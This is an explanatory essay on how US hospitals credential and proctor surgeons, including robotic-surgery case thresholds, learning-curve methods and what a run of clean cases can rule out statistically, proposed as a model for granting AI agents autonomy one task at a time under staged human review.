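# Proctored Autonomy for AI Agents, Modeled on Surgical Credentialing

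## How does a hospital decide what a surgeon may do alone?

In surgical credentialing, a hospital checks a surgeon's qualifications, decides which operations the surgeon may perform there, and keeps reviewing the results. In the United States, federal rules require some version of this process at every hospital that takes part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Credentialing has recently become a candidate model for AI too, because AI systems have begun to make decisions with real consequences. Utah's 2026 trials of AI prescribing, in which physicians review the system's decisions in stages, follow a similar pattern.

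Some surgical competence shows only on real patients. A surgeon can learn a great deal from studying anatomy, practising stitches on a model and assisting at operations for years, but none of this proves that she can run an operation herself when the bleeding will not stop. So someone has to let her operate before the proof is complete, and it is less complete for some surgeons than for others. The American College of Surgeons, in its *Statement on Credentialing and Privileging and Volume Performance Issues* (2018), notes that experience with complex operations varies widely among training programmes and their graduates, and that worries about too little independent operating during training have led to closer scrutiny of surgeons in their first years of practice.

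### The vocabulary

*Credentialing*, in its strict sense, means checking a practitioner's licence, training, experience and record at their source. The medical staff office contacts the licensing board or the training programme instead of relying on the applicant's photocopies. A *privilege* is a hospital's permission for one practitioner to perform a named procedure or type of care there. It is narrower than a state medical licence and applies only at the hospital that grants it, so a surgeon may hold a privilege at one hospital and lack it at another. The American College of Surgeons describes a range from a single broad permission for general surgery to detailed lists of procedures and parts of the body. Some hospitals also separate "core" privileges from "advanced" ones, which cover procedures that carry more risk and may need particular skills or equipment.

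A *proctor* is a qualified peer who observes or reviews early cases to confirm competence the practitioner should already have. A *preceptor* is a supervisor who teaches a skill the practitioner does not yet have. *Developing a training-up policy for APPs* (2018), a Credentialing Resource Center guide to widening the privileges of physician assistants and similar staff, warns that the two terms are not interchangeable and requires a preceptor to supervise directly and be physically present. A preceptor expects a learner to be clumsy, but clumsiness in front of a proctor counts against the surgeon. For new technologies, the College of Surgeons recommends laboratory training, then a period of supervised practice under a preceptor, then a period of proctored practice.

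A hospital carries out a *focused evaluation*, a time-limited review of performance, for every new privilege or when a concern arises. Proctoring is one of the main tools of this review. *Ongoing evaluation* is the routine review of performance data for as long as the practitioner holds privileges. Hospitals abbreviate the two as FPPE and OPPE, for focused and ongoing professional practice evaluation.

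Three more terms are useful in arguments about how much supervision is enough. A *learning curve* is the change in a practitioner's results as they perform more cases. A *case threshold* is the number of cases a hospital requires before it reduces supervision or grants or renews a privilege. *Case mix* is the difficulty and variety of the cases on which reviewers judge someone. A reviewer learns less from twenty straightforward gallbladder removals than from twenty that include a few inflamed and scarred gallbladders.

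### Who makes the rules

The US Code of Federal Regulations sets "conditions of participation" that a hospital must meet to take part in Medicare and in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. *§ 482.12 Condition of participation* (2021) makes the hospital's governing body, usually a board of trustees or directors, legally responsible for the hospital's conduct. *§ 482.22 Condition of participation* (2020) also requires the hospital to have an organised medical staff, the body of doctors who practise there. Its members examine candidates' credentials and periodically appraise one another.

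A separate rule for surgery in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires hospitals to set out surgical privileges for everyone who operates, "in accordance with the competencies of each practitioner", and requires the surgical service to keep a roster of what each practitioner may do. Under the rules, according to NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), all patient care is either provided by a practitioner working within their privileges or follows that practitioner's orders. The rules don't specify how a hospital should determine a surgeon's competencies.

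Most of the method comes from the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals. A hospital may use Joint Commission accreditation to show that it meets the federal conditions, an arrangement called deemed status. According to the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*, surveyors arrive unannounced and use interviews, documents and direct observation. The Joint Commission requires focused and ongoing evaluation, and its requirements are more detailed than the federal duty to appraise members "periodically".

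In January 2026 the Joint Commission introduced a shorter manual, which cut the number of hospital requirements from 1,551 to 774, according to *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026). The medical staff standards have new numbers, but in *Accreditation 360* (2025), a webinar for hospitals, the Joint Commission said that the chapter contained no new concepts and that expectations had not changed. Its comparison of the old and new text confirms this for the steps relevant here.

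| Step | Standard until the end of 2025 | Standard from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources to support the privilege | MS.06.01.01 | MS.17.01.01 |
| Verification of identity, licence, training and competence | MS.06.01.03 | MS.17.01.03 |
| Criteria for the privilege, data bank query, surgical roster | MS.06.01.05 | MS.17.02.01 |
| Fair and timely decision | MS.06.01.07 | MS.17.02.03 |
| Expedited approval | MS.06.01.11 | MS.17.03.01 |
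| Temporary privileges | MS.06.01.13 | MS.17.04.01 |
| Peer recommendations | MS.07.01.03 | MS.18.01.01 |
| Focused evaluation | MS.08.01.01 | MS.18.02.01 |
| Ongoing evaluation | MS.08.01.03 | MS.18.02.03 |
| Handling of reported concerns | MS.09.01.01 | MS.18.03.01 |
| Fair hearing and appeal | MS.10.01.01 | MS.18.04.01 |

### One surgeon's application

Suppose a general surgeon with ten years in practice moves to a new hospital. She is board certified, meaning a specialty board has confirmed her training and examined her. At her last hospital she learned to repair hernias with a surgical robot, first under a preceptor and then on her own. She applies to the new hospital for general surgical privileges and, separately, for permission to use the robot.

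Before a hospital evaluates a surgeon, the Joint Commission requires it to determine whether it has the space, equipment, staff and money to support each privilege she requests. Even a skilled surgeon can't use a robot at night if no nurse on that shift can set it up. If the technology is new to the hospital, the American College of Surgeons recommends that a committee of surgeons first decide whether patients need access to it and whether it differs enough from existing procedures to justify a separate privilege. Robotic hernia repair raises the second question because the operation is old and only the instrument is new.

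The hospital next checks the applicant's current hospital badge or government photo ID to make sure she is the person in the documents. It then verifies in writing her current licence, relevant training and current competence. It goes to the primary source whenever feasible, or pays a credentials verification organisation to do so. The applicant also submits a statement that she has no health problem that could affect her ability to do the work. For a surgeon entering practice for the first time, the College of Surgeons also recommends a careful review of the case logs from training.

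The hospital must also query the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database, when a practitioner applies for a staff position or for privileges, and every two years after that, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information which hospitals must request from the National Practitioner Data Bank* (2026). According to the NPDB's *Hospitals* page, hospitals are the only health care entities with a federal duty to do so. An older edition of the NPDB's guidebook (2001) lists the contents as malpractice payments, exclusions from Medicare and Medicaid, and certain adverse actions by licensing boards, hospitals and professional societies. It describes the data bank as primarily a flagging system, meant to prompt a fuller review. A clean result is weak evidence of skill because the data bank only includes problems that somebody has already acted on. A surgeon with poor outcomes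 whom nobody has sued or sanctioned looks the same in it as an excellent one.

The hospital then decides whether all this qualifies the surgeon for a robotic privilege. The Joint Commission requires each hospital to have criteria, which the medical staff recommends and the governing body approves. They must cover licence, specific training, physical ability to do the procedure, a recommendation from peers or teachers, and any performance data supplied by other hospitals where the applicant currently holds privileges. The peer must come from the same discipline and know the applicant's work personally. The recommendation covers technical skill, clinical judgement, communication and behaviour. Departments often add a minimum number of cases, though the American College of Surgeons doubts that anyone can set a meaningful number for rare operations. Board certification helps, but the governing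 body must ensure that privileges never depend on it alone.

In the usual route, according to the Credentialing Resource Center, the department chair reviews a surgeon's request for privileges and makes a recommendation, the credentials committee and the medical executive committee do the same in turn, and the governing body decides. The Joint Commission allows a shorter path, in which the board delegates the decision to at least two of its voting members. An applicant usually cannot take that path if she has involuntarily lost privileges elsewhere, or if someone has successfully challenged her licence. The chief executive may also grant temporary privileges on the recommendation of the medical staff president. For a new applicant still waiting for the full decision, these last no more than 120 days.

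After this process, the hospital's roster lists the surgeon for robotic surgery, but nobody there has yet seen her operate.

### Focused evaluation and the three ways to proctor

Focused evaluation starts on the day a privilege is granted. In an example from the Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, a page of guidance for hospitals, a practitioner receives temporary privileges on July 1 and the governing body does not meet until September 15, but the evaluation still starts on July 1. The hospital therefore grants permission before it gathers its own evidence of competence, a risk it cannot avoid because that evidence comes from work on real patients.

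The hospital must carry out such an evaluation for every new privilege, whether the practitioner is a newcomer or has worked there for years. According to the guidance, "There is no exemption based on board certification, documented experience, or reputation." The hospital must decide beforehand what criteria it will use, how it will draw up a monitoring plan for the particular privilege, how long monitoring will last, and when it will bring in an outside reviewer. It should consider both quantitative evidence, such as infection rates, and qualitative evidence, such as whether an operation was appropriate.

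The evidence has to include work at the hospital that granted the privilege. When a practitioner has few cases there, data from another hospital may supplement the local record but cannot replace it. This rule makes sense if, as the American College of Surgeons argues, good results reflect the hospital and its staff as well as the surgeon. In that case, doing well with one team does not show that a surgeon will do well with another.

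How a hospital gathers the evidence depends on the type of care. Stony Brook University Hospital's *Important Information Regarding Your Clinical Privileges*, the packet that this New York hospital sends to newly privileged staff with its March 2025 policy, distinguishes three methods:

- In a *prospective* review, the surgeon presents the case and the planned treatment, or hands over the case documents, and the evaluator considers whether to concur.
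- In a *concurrent* review, the evaluator watches the procedure in real time.
- In a *retrospective* review, the evaluator examines the case after care has ended, and may interview people who took part in it.

Each method can miss problems that another would catch. Discussing a case beforehand tests the surgeon's judgement, including when not to operate, but a surgeon can describe a good plan and carry it out badly. Watching the operation shows the surgeon's technique and puts a second expert in the room if something goes wrong, but it takes up that expert's afternoon. Reading the record afterward takes little time and can cover the patient's recovery, which an observer in the operating room can't see. However, it relies on notes that the surgeon under review largely wrote, and it happens too late to help that patient.

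The methods fit a more general distinction between *review before action*, in which a supervisor must approve each decision before it takes effect, and *review after action*, in which the supervisor checks all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. Prospective review counts as review before action only if the surgeon needs the evaluator's agreement to go ahead. Concurrent proctoring falls somewhere between the two, because the proctor can speak up during the operation but need not approve each step.

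Stony Brook requires at least three completed evaluations within six months of the start of clinical work. A practitioner who holds only core privileges submits three that represent her practice. One who also holds more specialised "Category 1" privileges submits two for the core and one for any one of her Category 1 privileges. If the hospital puts robotic surgery in Category 1, a single robotic case could meet the minimum for that category, and a surgeon with several Category 1 privileges could apparently pass with only one of them reviewed. This seems hard to reconcile with a Joint Commission rule that covers every new privilege. The chief of service can ask for more evaluations, and the hospital uses separate forms for privileges it grants only with proctoring.

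Huntington Hospital's *Proctoring Protocol for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation* (2025) leaves the number of cases to each privilege form but is stricter about what counts as a case. Proctoring covers the first cases a practitioner performs at the hospital, so she cannot wait for a convenient patient. One trip to the operating room counts as one case, even if she performs several procedures. The protocol combines direct observation with record review and requires at least two different proctors. It does not require a proctor in an emergency, which is sensible but means the hardest cases may go unobserved.

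Huntington also specifies six things the proctor assesses for a procedure: whether the operation was indicated, whether the record documents the patient's informed consent, how the surgeon prepared the patient, her technique, how she managed recovery, and whether she recognised complications and dealt with them. Because the list includes care before and after surgery, a proctor cannot complete it by watching only the operation.

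At Huntington, the section or department chair, or the chief of staff, releases a surgeon from proctoring if the reports show satisfactory care across the required number and mix of cases, and then informs the credentials and executive committees. Similarly, when Stony Brook grants privileges only "with proctoring", the department's credentials committee decides when to remove the condition, and the matter does not go back to the hospital's Medical Board. So the original grant goes through the whole hierarchy, but colleagues in the department can decide by themselves to let the surgeon operate unsupervised. These colleagues know the work best, but they will also share an on-call rota with her.

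Both hospitals make exceptions to focused evaluation, despite the Joint Commission's rule. Stony Brook excuses doctors who finished their training there within the past year, if the programme director attests to their competence. This is defensible because the Joint Commission intends the evaluation for people who lack documented evidence of competence at that organisation, and a recent trainee has years of it. Huntington may waive proctoring for a board-certified practitioner who completed it when previously on staff and is now rejoining. That record is also evidence from the same hospital, though it may be old. However, the Joint Commission says that board certification cannot earn an exemption.

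### Keeping the privilege and losing it

Ongoing evaluation begins once the focused evaluation ends. Each department chooses the data, the medical staff approves the choice, and the hospital uses the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke a privilege. The University of Kansas Hospital's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation* (2023) allows data from electronic records, chart reviews, patient surveys, reports on clinical work and behaviour, and peer evaluations. It requires at least three chart reviews or peer evaluations every six months for a practitioner without electronic data. HSHS's *Medical Staff OPPE Policy* (2024) sets an eight-month cycle. Hospitals often fall short of such policies. Vargas reports that three of the ten medical staff requirements surveyors cited most often in 2025 concerned ongoing evaluation.

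The Joint Commission lets a hospital grant privileges for up to three years, or less where the law sets a shorter period, and the American College of Surgeons found two-year cycles common in 2018. At renewal, the hospital checks the surgeon's licence again and reviews her performance there. If it has too little data on her, it also asks for peer recommendations. The hospital must query the federal data bank every two years, regardless of its own renewal cycle. It can meet the Joint Commission's query requirement by subscribing to new reports as they arrive, provided it made a first query for each practitioner. Renewal also gives the hospital a chance to notice when a surgeon no longer regularly does something she once did well. If she has rarely used the surgical robot in two years, the College suggests that she may need a new focused evaluation or a mentor for it.

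A hospital can resume focused evaluation at any time if a concern arises. Hospitals must define the triggers, which may be a single incident or a trend. Stony Brook's include serious injuries, near misses and unusual patterns of care, and its possible responses include chart review, proctoring, retraining, medical treatment and review by an outside expert. Under its policy, doubts about one privilege should not affect others in good standing. The Joint Commission's old standard included the same note, but the text of the 2026 requirement does not. The principle is worth keeping because a hospital that can withdraw a surgeon's robotic surgery privilege and leave the rest of the practice alone can act on a doubt earlier than if its only choice is to end the surgeon's career.

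If the evaluator sees imminent danger, Stony Brook's chief of service or chief medical officer can stop the surgeon from using the privilege. Less urgent cases go through the committees. If the medical executive committee recommends ending or reducing her privileges because of doubts about her qualifications, behaviour or competence, she is entitled to a hearing and an appeal. The Joint Commission requires impartial peers on the hearing committee and an appeal process involving the governing body. A surgeon who only fails to submit enough evaluations has fewer rights. Stony Brook gives her one more month, then treats the privilege as voluntarily relinquished, with no formal hearing. At Huntington, the privilege expires without a hearing if she did not take the steps needed to finish.

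Restrictions can follow a surgeon to her next job. Hospitals must report certain actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) if they result from professional review of a physician's competence or conduct that affects or could affect a patient's welfare, according to the NPDB's guidebook. Proctoring is sometimes reportable. Under the guidebook's test, quoted by the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, a hospital must report a restriction of privileges if professional review leads it to assign a proctor and the surgeon cannot perform certain procedures without the proctor's approval or presence for more than 30 days. A requirement that applies to everybody is probably not reportable, according to *Is It Reportable?* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The same proctoring may therefore be routine for a newcomer but go on an established surgeon's permanent record. A hospital that wants to avoid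 reporting a surgeon has a reason to keep the proctoring to 30 days or less.

In Britain, the main check on surgeons comes from the national regulator, the General Medical Council. It decides whether each doctor keeps a licence to practise, normally every five years and based on annual appraisals. National Health Service (NHS) hospitals appoint surgeons to posts but have no general equivalent of the American list of privileges. The closest parallel is NHS guidance from 2003, which told doctors to seek approval from their hospital's clinical governance committee before using an interventional procedure that was new to their own practice. American hospitals must repeatedly decide narrower questions than whether a doctor should keep a licence.

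### From surgeons to AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions with real effects, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy, rather than only giving advice, such as suggesting a dose to a physician. *Proctored autonomy* means giving an agent authority over one type of task at a time and reducing supervision as its reviewed record grows. The type of task corresponds to a surgeon's privilege. It might be renewing blood pressure prescriptions for stable patients, rather than practicing medicine as a whole. A physician might at first approve every decision before it takes effect, then check every decision afterwards, and eventually check only a sample.

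The record supporting each step would consist largely of agreements and disagreements between the agent and its reviewer. The *concordance rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the agent's decision, would serve some of the same purposes as a proctor's signed forms. The rate depends on both the agent's decisions and the reviewer's checking. *Automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can therefore raise the rate even when the agent has not improved.

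## How many supervised cases are enough?

American hospitals usually require about three supervised cases for robotic surgery. Huffman, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?*, reviewed the policies of 42 hospitals across the United States. Most policies used a fixed number of proctored cases as a substitute for measuring proficiency. The number averaged 3.24 and ranged from one to ten. Thirty-four of the policies also had rules for keeping robotic surgery privileges. Where they gave a number, it averaged about seven robotic cases a year and ranged from one to fifteen. Only 11 policies limited how long a surgeon could go between cases. Without a limit, a surgeon can do all the required cases in January and no more until the next year.

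The policies rarely mentioned objective assessments of performance or monitoring of patients' outcomes, and Huffman and colleagues concluded that they were probably inadequate. However, the study compared only documents, so it doesn't show whether a hospital that requires one proctored case has more complications than a hospital that requires ten. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* acknowledges that no data yet link credentialing to a surgeon's performance or patients' outcomes.

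### What surgeons think the number should be

Many surgeons think three is too few. *Credentialing and Patient Safety in Robotic Gynecologic Surgery* (Silverstein, Moore and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of fully qualified surgeons ("attendings") and trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology programmes, with 265 respondents in 2013 and 102 in 2021. The share who thought a surgeon needed more than 20 cases rose from 29% to 70% among attendings and from 58% to 93% among trainees. The share of attendings who reported a protocol for maintaining robotic credentials also rose, from 27% to 90%. But in both years, most attendings reported that they needed one to five proctored cases before using the robot independently.

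These are opinions, and the second survey was much smaller than the first. The respondents in 2021 had also done more robotic surgery, which could have shown them how long it takes to learn. But a surgeon who has already done 50 cases can recommend that newcomers do 20 without having to do any more themselves.

Some of the gap arises because supervised cases can serve two purposes. A surgeon might need twenty cases with a preceptor to learn an operation, but only three with a proctor to confirm that she has learned it. Harley, Ruseckaite and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for robotic credentialling in reconstructive and functional urology. Consensus study*, asked an international panel about each number separately. The panel agreed on a minimum of 20 mentored cases but never agreed on a number of proctored cases. The median answer for proctored cases in the first round was three, but that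 survey offered only one, two, three or five as answers, so the median partly reflects those choices.

Three proctored cases could therefore be a reasonable final check on a surgeon who has already learned the operation. But most of the American policies that Huffman and colleagues read required only a training course and a few proctored cases. If the course used simulators and animal tissue, the proctored cases may be the surgeon's first robotic operations on patients. The proctor then observes a surgeon at the start of her learning curve and approves her after only a few cases.

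Other professional bodies have come up with different numbers, or with none:

- The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends three to five proctored cases and then 20 to 24 procedures a year, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review of lawsuits and complications.
- A task force of the Royal College of Surgeons of England asks for ten proctored cases, or five after a robotic fellowship, as Burke, Devine and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic surgery governance structures*, report. Another British guideline in the same review sets no minimum or maximum and leaves it to the proctor and the surgeon to agree when she is safe.
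- In *The development of a robotic gynaecological surgery training curriculum*, 54% of the experts wanted the proctor to judge the trainee competent and also wanted at least 15 directly supervised cases.
- *Recommendations for a standardised educational program in robot assisted gynaecological surgery*, a European consensus, avoids a volume criterion altogether because studies put proficiency anywhere from 10 to 100 procedures.

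After the review of American policies, some of the same researchers tried to replace the case count with a better standard. Stefanidis, Huffman and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing*, invited 28 robotic surgery experts to a conference, drew up 91 possible criteria and put them through three rounds of voting. They kept the 76 that at least 80% of the experts supported. The experts agreed that hospitals should grant privileges after reviewing video of the surgeon operating and confirming that she meets defined proficiency benchmarks. Their recommendations also cover proctoring and continued monitoring of outcomes. The list is sensible, but it is expert opinion, and hospitals don't have to follow it. In May 2026, robotic general surgery still had no universally accepted credentialing standard, according to Harris, Mohan and colleagues (2026),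 in *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery*.

The one piece of evidence for going beyond three supervised cases concerns continued use of the robot rather than safety. Fox (2025), in *Special Session Focuses on Credentialing and Privileging in Robotic Surgery*, reports a talk by Thomas Varghese, a thoracic surgeon at the University of Utah, who said that surgeons who do more than three cases with a proctor, and more than 20 in their first 90 days, are much more likely to keep using the robot. This is useful to a hospital that has just bought a robot, but continued use doesn't show that a surgeon uses it well.

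At the same session, Alisa Coker described how Johns Hopkins came to have a robotic surgery policy. Its leaders rejected her first draft because they didn't want more bureaucracy. A few years later the hospital's malpractice insurer refused to cover robotic cases without some type of policy, and the hospital adopted one. An insurer can easily check whether a policy exists and whether a surgeon has done three cases, but it's much harder to check whether three was the right number.

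### Learning on gallbladders

The best-known learning curve in surgery comes from laparoscopic gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon works through small incisions with long instruments and watches a screen. She has to cut the short duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, but leave the main duct intact because it drains the liver. Mistaking one duct for the other can badly injure the patient.

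The technique spread fast. Surgeons in France first performed it in 1987 (Tang, 2021, *Surgical societies seek control of the "laparoscopic revolution"*). In October 1989, two surgeons from Nashville showed videos of it at the American College of Surgeons' annual congress and offered training courses, which filled almost at once. By 1993, surgeons used it for at least 80% of gallbladder removals in the United States and Canada. About 15,000 American surgeons trained in the technique between 1990 and 1992 (Deziel, 1995, *Laparoscopic General Surgery*). The training often began with a two- or three-day course that included practice on animals. The Society of American Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Surgeons warned that short courses without supervised hands-on training were not an acceptable substitute, which suggests that some surgeons were treating them as one.

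In the early years, surgeons injured the bile duct in about 0.5% of laparoscopic cases, which Deziel puts at two to five times the usual rate for open surgery. New York State reacted first. *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bernard and Hartman, 1993) reports that seven unusual and severe complications had alarmed the state's Department of Health. The department tabulated every adverse incident that hospitals had reported and estimated that serious injuries might be about 15 times as frequent as in open surgery. That estimate is far higher than Deziel's, but it covers serious injuries in general, including damage to major blood vessels, and is based on incident reports.

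In 1992 the department told hospitals to pay closer attention to credentialing, proctoring and outcomes, and reminded their boards that the new operation should carry no more risk than the old one. Hulka and Levy, in *Teaching and credentialing*, say that its guidelines required a surgeon to do at least 15 supervised laparoscopies before a hospital let them do the operation independently. They believed this was the first time an American state had imposed training guidelines on surgery. They report seven deaths, while Bernard and Hartman report seven severe complications. Bernard and Hartman are more likely to be right, since their paper is specifically about the department's investigation.

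Later studies suggest that fifteen was low, though it was a reasonable guess. Gibbs and Auerbach's *Learning Curves for New Procedures* summarises research by the Southern Surgeons Club, which pooled its members' results. In more than 8,000 laparoscopic gallbladder removals, the club recorded 15 bile duct injuries. The surgeon's experience was the only factor that significantly predicted an injury, and the statistical model estimated that 90% of injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 cases. Fifteen injuries are too few to show very precisely where the learning curve ends, but a Belgian survey found a similar pattern, with bile duct injuries in 1.3% of operations by surgeons who had done fewer than 50 cases and 0.35% after that.

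In the Belgian survey, surgeons with more than 100 cases still injured bile ducts. Gibbs and Auerbach cite research that attributes some of these injuries to how the anatomy looks on the screen, which is a problem for experienced surgeons as well as beginners. More supervised cases would do little about this, because the supervisor sees the same picture.

Surgeons who use the robot now face a second learning curve for the same operation. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) used Medicare claims from 2010 to 2019, covering 637,765 patients and 4,443 surgeons. They estimated how the rate of bile duct injury changed with a surgeon's robotic experience, and found that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic cases to match the national average for laparoscopic surgery. Over the decade, 87% of the surgeons did fewer than ten.

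This estimate is uncertain because few surgeons came close to 300 cases, so the far end of the curve depends on an unusual minority. The researchers also had to scale up Medicare cases to estimate each surgeon's full workload, and they assumed that a surgeon's first robotic case in the claims was her first ever. If some surgeons had already done robotic cases before 2010, the true curve is even longer. The exact figure may well be wrong, but these problems are too small to explain the gap between 300 cases and a requirement of three.

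### Why learning curves disagree

Estimates for other operations range from about ten cases to a thousand. Some of this variation exists because some operations are harder than others, but a lot of it comes from how researchers make the estimates.

*CUSUM learning curves* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into four kinds. A researcher can plot results against case number and look for where the line flattens. She can split the cases into groups and compare them, as the Belgian survey did at 50 cases. She can fit a regression, which estimates how risk changes with experience while allowing for other factors. Or she can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM), one of the most common methods in surgery.

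A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of how far each case falls from a target. For operating time, the total after *i* cases is

S_i = (Y_1 − Ȳ) + (Y_2 − Ȳ) + … + (Y_i − Ȳ),

where Y_1 is the time for the first case and Ȳ is the target. Early cases take longer than the target, so the total climbs. Once the surgeon gets faster than the target, it falls. Many studies take the peak as the moment she has overcome the learning curve.

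Most studies use the surgeon's own average time as the target, so the peak marks only the case at which she became faster than her own average. That average depends on how many cases the researcher included. If her times fall by the same amount with every case, the peak comes at about case 25 in a study of 50 cases and at about case 50 in a study of 100.

Lin and colleagues showed that this happens with real data. They analysed console times (how long the surgeon sits at the robot's controls) for 1,486 surgeons doing hernia repairs. For the group that had completed its first 20 cases fastest, the peak moved from case 14 to case 37 when they analysed 100 cases instead of 50. For prostate removal, the peak in the equivalent group moved from case 17 to case 49. The researchers work for Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot and has an interest in how long people think it takes to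 learn, but their argument is mathematical and anyone can check it.

The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Operating time is easy to record and changes quickly, so a study of a few surgeons can produce a neat curve. Patients care more about injuries, which are so rare that detecting any trend takes thousands of cases. A surgeon can also become fast well before she becomes safe. Case mix complicates both measures, because a surgeon who takes on harder patients as she improves may appear to stop improving. *Minimally Invasive Surgical Approaches to Colorectal Cancer* describes how some researchers now adjust the running total for case mix by comparing each result with the one expected for a patient in that condition. Hospitals can use similar charts to test a surgeon's results after every case, as a form of outcome review.

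Prior experience also changes the learning curve, though less predictably than one might expect. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports an expert consensus that laparoscopic experience, simulation and structured proctoring can cut the curve for selected procedures from more than 150 cases to as few as 12 to 15. But *What credentials are required for robotic-assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* (Harley, Fong and colleagues, 2023) describes two surgeons who had each done 300 laparoscopic repairs of pelvic organ prolapse and still needed 78 cases to learn the robotic version, judged by bladder and bowel injuries. In the early years of laparoscopic gallbladder surgery, one study found that senior trainees had about the same rate of adverse events as attendings with far more operating experience, even though the trainees had more complex patients.

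Teaching also affects how many cases a surgeon needs. In robotic pancreas surgery, the first generation of surgeons taught themselves and then mentored the second. The second generation began at a level the first had needed more than 90 cases to reach, according to Harley and colleagues in the same 2023 review.

| Operation | What the researchers measured | Cases needed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
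| Minimally invasive hysterectomy | Operating time | 10–36 | Lin and colleagues |
| Laparoscopic gallbladder removal | Proficiency, variously defined | 15–20 | Gibbs and Auerbach |
| Laparoscopic surgery for acid reflux | Proficiency, variously defined | 25–30 | Gibbs and Auerbach |
| Robotic prostate removal | Operating time | 40–100 | Lin and colleagues |
| Robotic hernia repair | Operating time | 43–138 | Lin and colleagues |
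| Robotic prolapse repair, after 300 laparoscopic repairs | Bladder and bowel injuries | 78 | Harley and colleagues (2023) |
| Open prostate removal | Operating time | 250–1,000 | Lin and colleagues |
| Robotic gallbladder removal | Bile duct injuries, compared with laparoscopic surgery | 300–450 | Sheetz and colleagues |

The two rows for gallbladder removal show how much the number of cases depends on the standard used. By the looser standard, a surgeon learns the laparoscopic operation in 15 to 20 cases. Matching an established rate of a rare injury takes hundreds of cases with the robotic version. A hospital that bases its case threshold on "the learning curve" has to decide which standard it means, and it can find a study to support almost any threshold it prefers.

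### Minimum annual volumes

A surgeon can also lose a skill by not using it, so many policies require a minimum number of cases each year. For some complex operations, surgeons who do more of them tend to have better results. Deziel writes that the best outcomes in laparoscopy depend on how regularly a surgeon performs the particular procedure. An annual minimum also gives the hospital a steady supply of recent cases to review.

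The task force of the Royal College of Surgeons of England wants 20 robotic cases a year, plus a simulator test for anyone who has been inactive for more than 90 days. It exempts surgeons who do more than 50 cases in two years. Deaconess Hospital, in the United States, asks for 20 cases every two years. A surgeon who falls short must do one case satisfactorily with a proctor before renewing the privilege, and one who has done fewer than three cases restarts the credentialing process. This is better than a simple cut-off because a surgeon who falls slightly short faces only a small check.

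The American College of Surgeons is skeptical of minimum case numbers for specific procedures in general, not only for rare operations. It accepts that higher volume tends to go with better results, but some surgeons who do relatively few complex operations have excellent outcomes. It would rather hospitals look at how a surgeon selects patients, her experience with similar operations, and her risk-adjusted short-term and long-term outcomes.

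It's also hard to tell whether high volume makes surgeons skilled or results from their skill, since doctors send more patients to surgeons with good reputations. Similarly, in the data Lin and colleagues analysed, surgeons who completed their first 20 robotic cases in 13 weeks were faster than those who took longer, but they were faster from the first case. The researchers suspect these surgeons arrived with more experience, so doing more cases might not make a slow surgeon as fast as the faster group.

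A minimum meant to protect patients can also harm them if it gives surgeons a reason to choose a riskier operation. Sheetz and colleagues question the practice of performing gallbladder removal, a familiar operation, with a robot in order to build robotic skills or meet local credentialing standards. The patient could have had the laparoscopic operation, which has a lower risk of bile duct injury.

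These objections are good reasons not to treat the number of cases as proof of skill. But a low count is still useful for deciding which surgeons to review more closely, such as one who has done the operation only twice in two years. Deaconess more or less uses it that way.

### What a clean record can rule out

A hospital needs to know how long surgeons take to learn, and also how much it can conclude from the cases it has watched. Suppose a surgeon has done *n* supervised cases without causing serious harm. How high could her true rate of serious harm still be?

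If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above the upper 95% confidence limit, a run of *n* clean cases would happen less than one time in twenty. For large *n*, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons for runs of more than 30 cases. It appeared during the boom in laparoscopic surgery, when some surgeons were reporting complication rates of zero.

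| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the true rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Average American requirement for robotic surgery |
| 10 | 26% | Highest requirement among the 42 American hospitals |
| 20 | 14% | Mentored cases agreed by the urology panel |
| 250 | 1.2% | Utah's first threshold for AI prescribing |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Utah's first threshold plus the 1,000 patients of its next stage |

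To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a reviewer needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. A surgeon who does 20 robotic operations a year would need 1,500 years. An AI agent that renews prescriptions might reach 30,000 in weeks, but someone would still have to confirm that every renewal was harmless. With one failure in n cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 4.7/n, so the same assurance takes roughly 47,000 cases.

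The 63% in the first row is the highest rate of harm that three clean cases, taken on their own, fail to rule out at this level of confidence. It is not an estimate of how often surgeons harm their patients. Nobody at the hospital seriously believes that a board-certified surgeon injures most of the people she operates on, because they already know about her training, references and record elsewhere. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not happened yet, argues that an estimate should include this kind of knowledge. Leaving it out to be cautious can backfire when someone uses the resulting figure to make a decision.

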